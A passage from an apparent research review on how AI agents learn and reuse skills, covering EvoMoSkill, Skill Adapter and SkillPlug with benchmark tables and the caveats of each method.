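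An agent with time to spare could also practise on a copy of the files and deliver only the attempt it rates highest, before the user gives any feedback. Tan and colleagues didn't test this way of delivering work, but the private attempts suggest it could help. On 100 research tasks, the seven attempts averaged 29.9. Picking the one the model rated highest, using criteria based only on the task description, would have raised the average to 44.1. The approach wouldn't work for tasks the agent can't rehearse, such as negotiating with a customer.

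### Shared skills with local changes

An agent can also combine a library with single-task learning. It takes the general procedure from the library and learns the new task's exceptions from a few trials. Storing these exceptions separately prevents them from making the general skill worse for other tasks.

*EvoMoSkill* (Feng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) applies this division to types of task. One shared skill is always in the prompt, and a router model adds at most one expert skill suited to the task. When the agent fails on several types of task for the same reason, a stronger model revises the shared skill. If the failures are limited to one type, it revises that type's expert skill. The table shows scores averaged over three agent models. SearchQA is a set of questions to answer from search results.

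| Skills | ALFWorld | SearchQA | Spreadsheets |
|---|---|---|---|
| One skill for all tasks | 81.6 | 79.6 | 42.7 |
| Expert skills only | 84.3 | 81.2 | 44.6 |
| One skill per type, with fixed routing | 87.1 | 82.2 | 50.3 |
| Shared skill and expert skills | 90.1 | 83.4 | 50.8 |

Most of the gain came from giving each type of task its own skill. The full system added three more points on ALFWorld but only half a point on spreadsheets. The gain depended on choosing the right expert. Across all three benchmarks, the agents averaged 74.8 with the router's choice, 67.7 with only the shared skill and 65.5 with a random expert. Each expert skill draws on many training tasks of its type, so these results don't show what a few trials on one new task would add.

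In *Skill Adapter*, Zhuang, Gou and colleagues (2026) make the local part smaller by leaving the general skill unchanged and storing each user's requirements as an adapter, a short set of changes with conditions for when it applies. For example, a general skill for translating contracts could have an adapter for a user who wants to keep the original page layout. One model writes and revises the adapters, and a second chooses skills and adapters as the task progresses. Zhuang and colleagues train both models with reinforcement learning but keep the agent itself frozen.

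| | SkillRL | Skill Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 87.1% | 95.5% |
| WebShop | 72.7% | 81.5% |
| SkillsBench | 21.4% | 38.6% |

Better selection explains part of this lead. Averaged over the three benchmarks, the success rate was 52.8 percent with neither model trained, 65.3 percent with only the selecting model trained and 71.9 percent with both. Zhuang and colleagues took the "user requirements" from the wording of the benchmark tasks rather than from real users, so it is unclear whether an adapter based on one person's feedback would still help that person a month later. As with other libraries, performance fell as irrelevant skills accumulated. With 1,000 skills, Skill Adapter's success rate dropped from about 95 to 80 percent, and SkillRL's from 87 to 60.

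In robotics, *SkillPlug* (Ding and Wang, 2026) combines shared skills with a handful of demonstrations of each new task. The skills are vectors inside a neural network rather than text or code, and the network learns four or eight of them from demonstrations of many tasks. One skill opens the gripper whatever the scene looks like, and another moves the arm forward. For a new task, Ding and Wang freeze the skills and the part of the network that processes camera images. They train only the router, which controls how the skills are mixed, and the final part, which turns the result into movements.

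| Test | Demonstrations per new task | Success without SkillPlug | Success with SkillPlug |
|---|---|---|---|
| DISCOVERSE, four simulated tasks | 10 | 29.7% | 47.8% |
| LIBERO, three sets of simulated tasks | 5 | 44.9% | 83.2% |
| Real robot arm, three tasks | 5 | 30% | 58% |

The networks without SkillPlug had trained on the same earlier tasks, so the gain comes from how SkillPlug stores and reuses that experience. However, Ding and Wang adjusted only the final part of those networks for each new task, and retraining more of each network might have reduced SkillPlug's advantage. Building the shared skills also required many demonstrations, 2,100 across seven tasks for the DISCOVERSE results. The skills stay fixed afterwards, so SkillPlug may adapt poorly to a task that needs a movement none of them covers.
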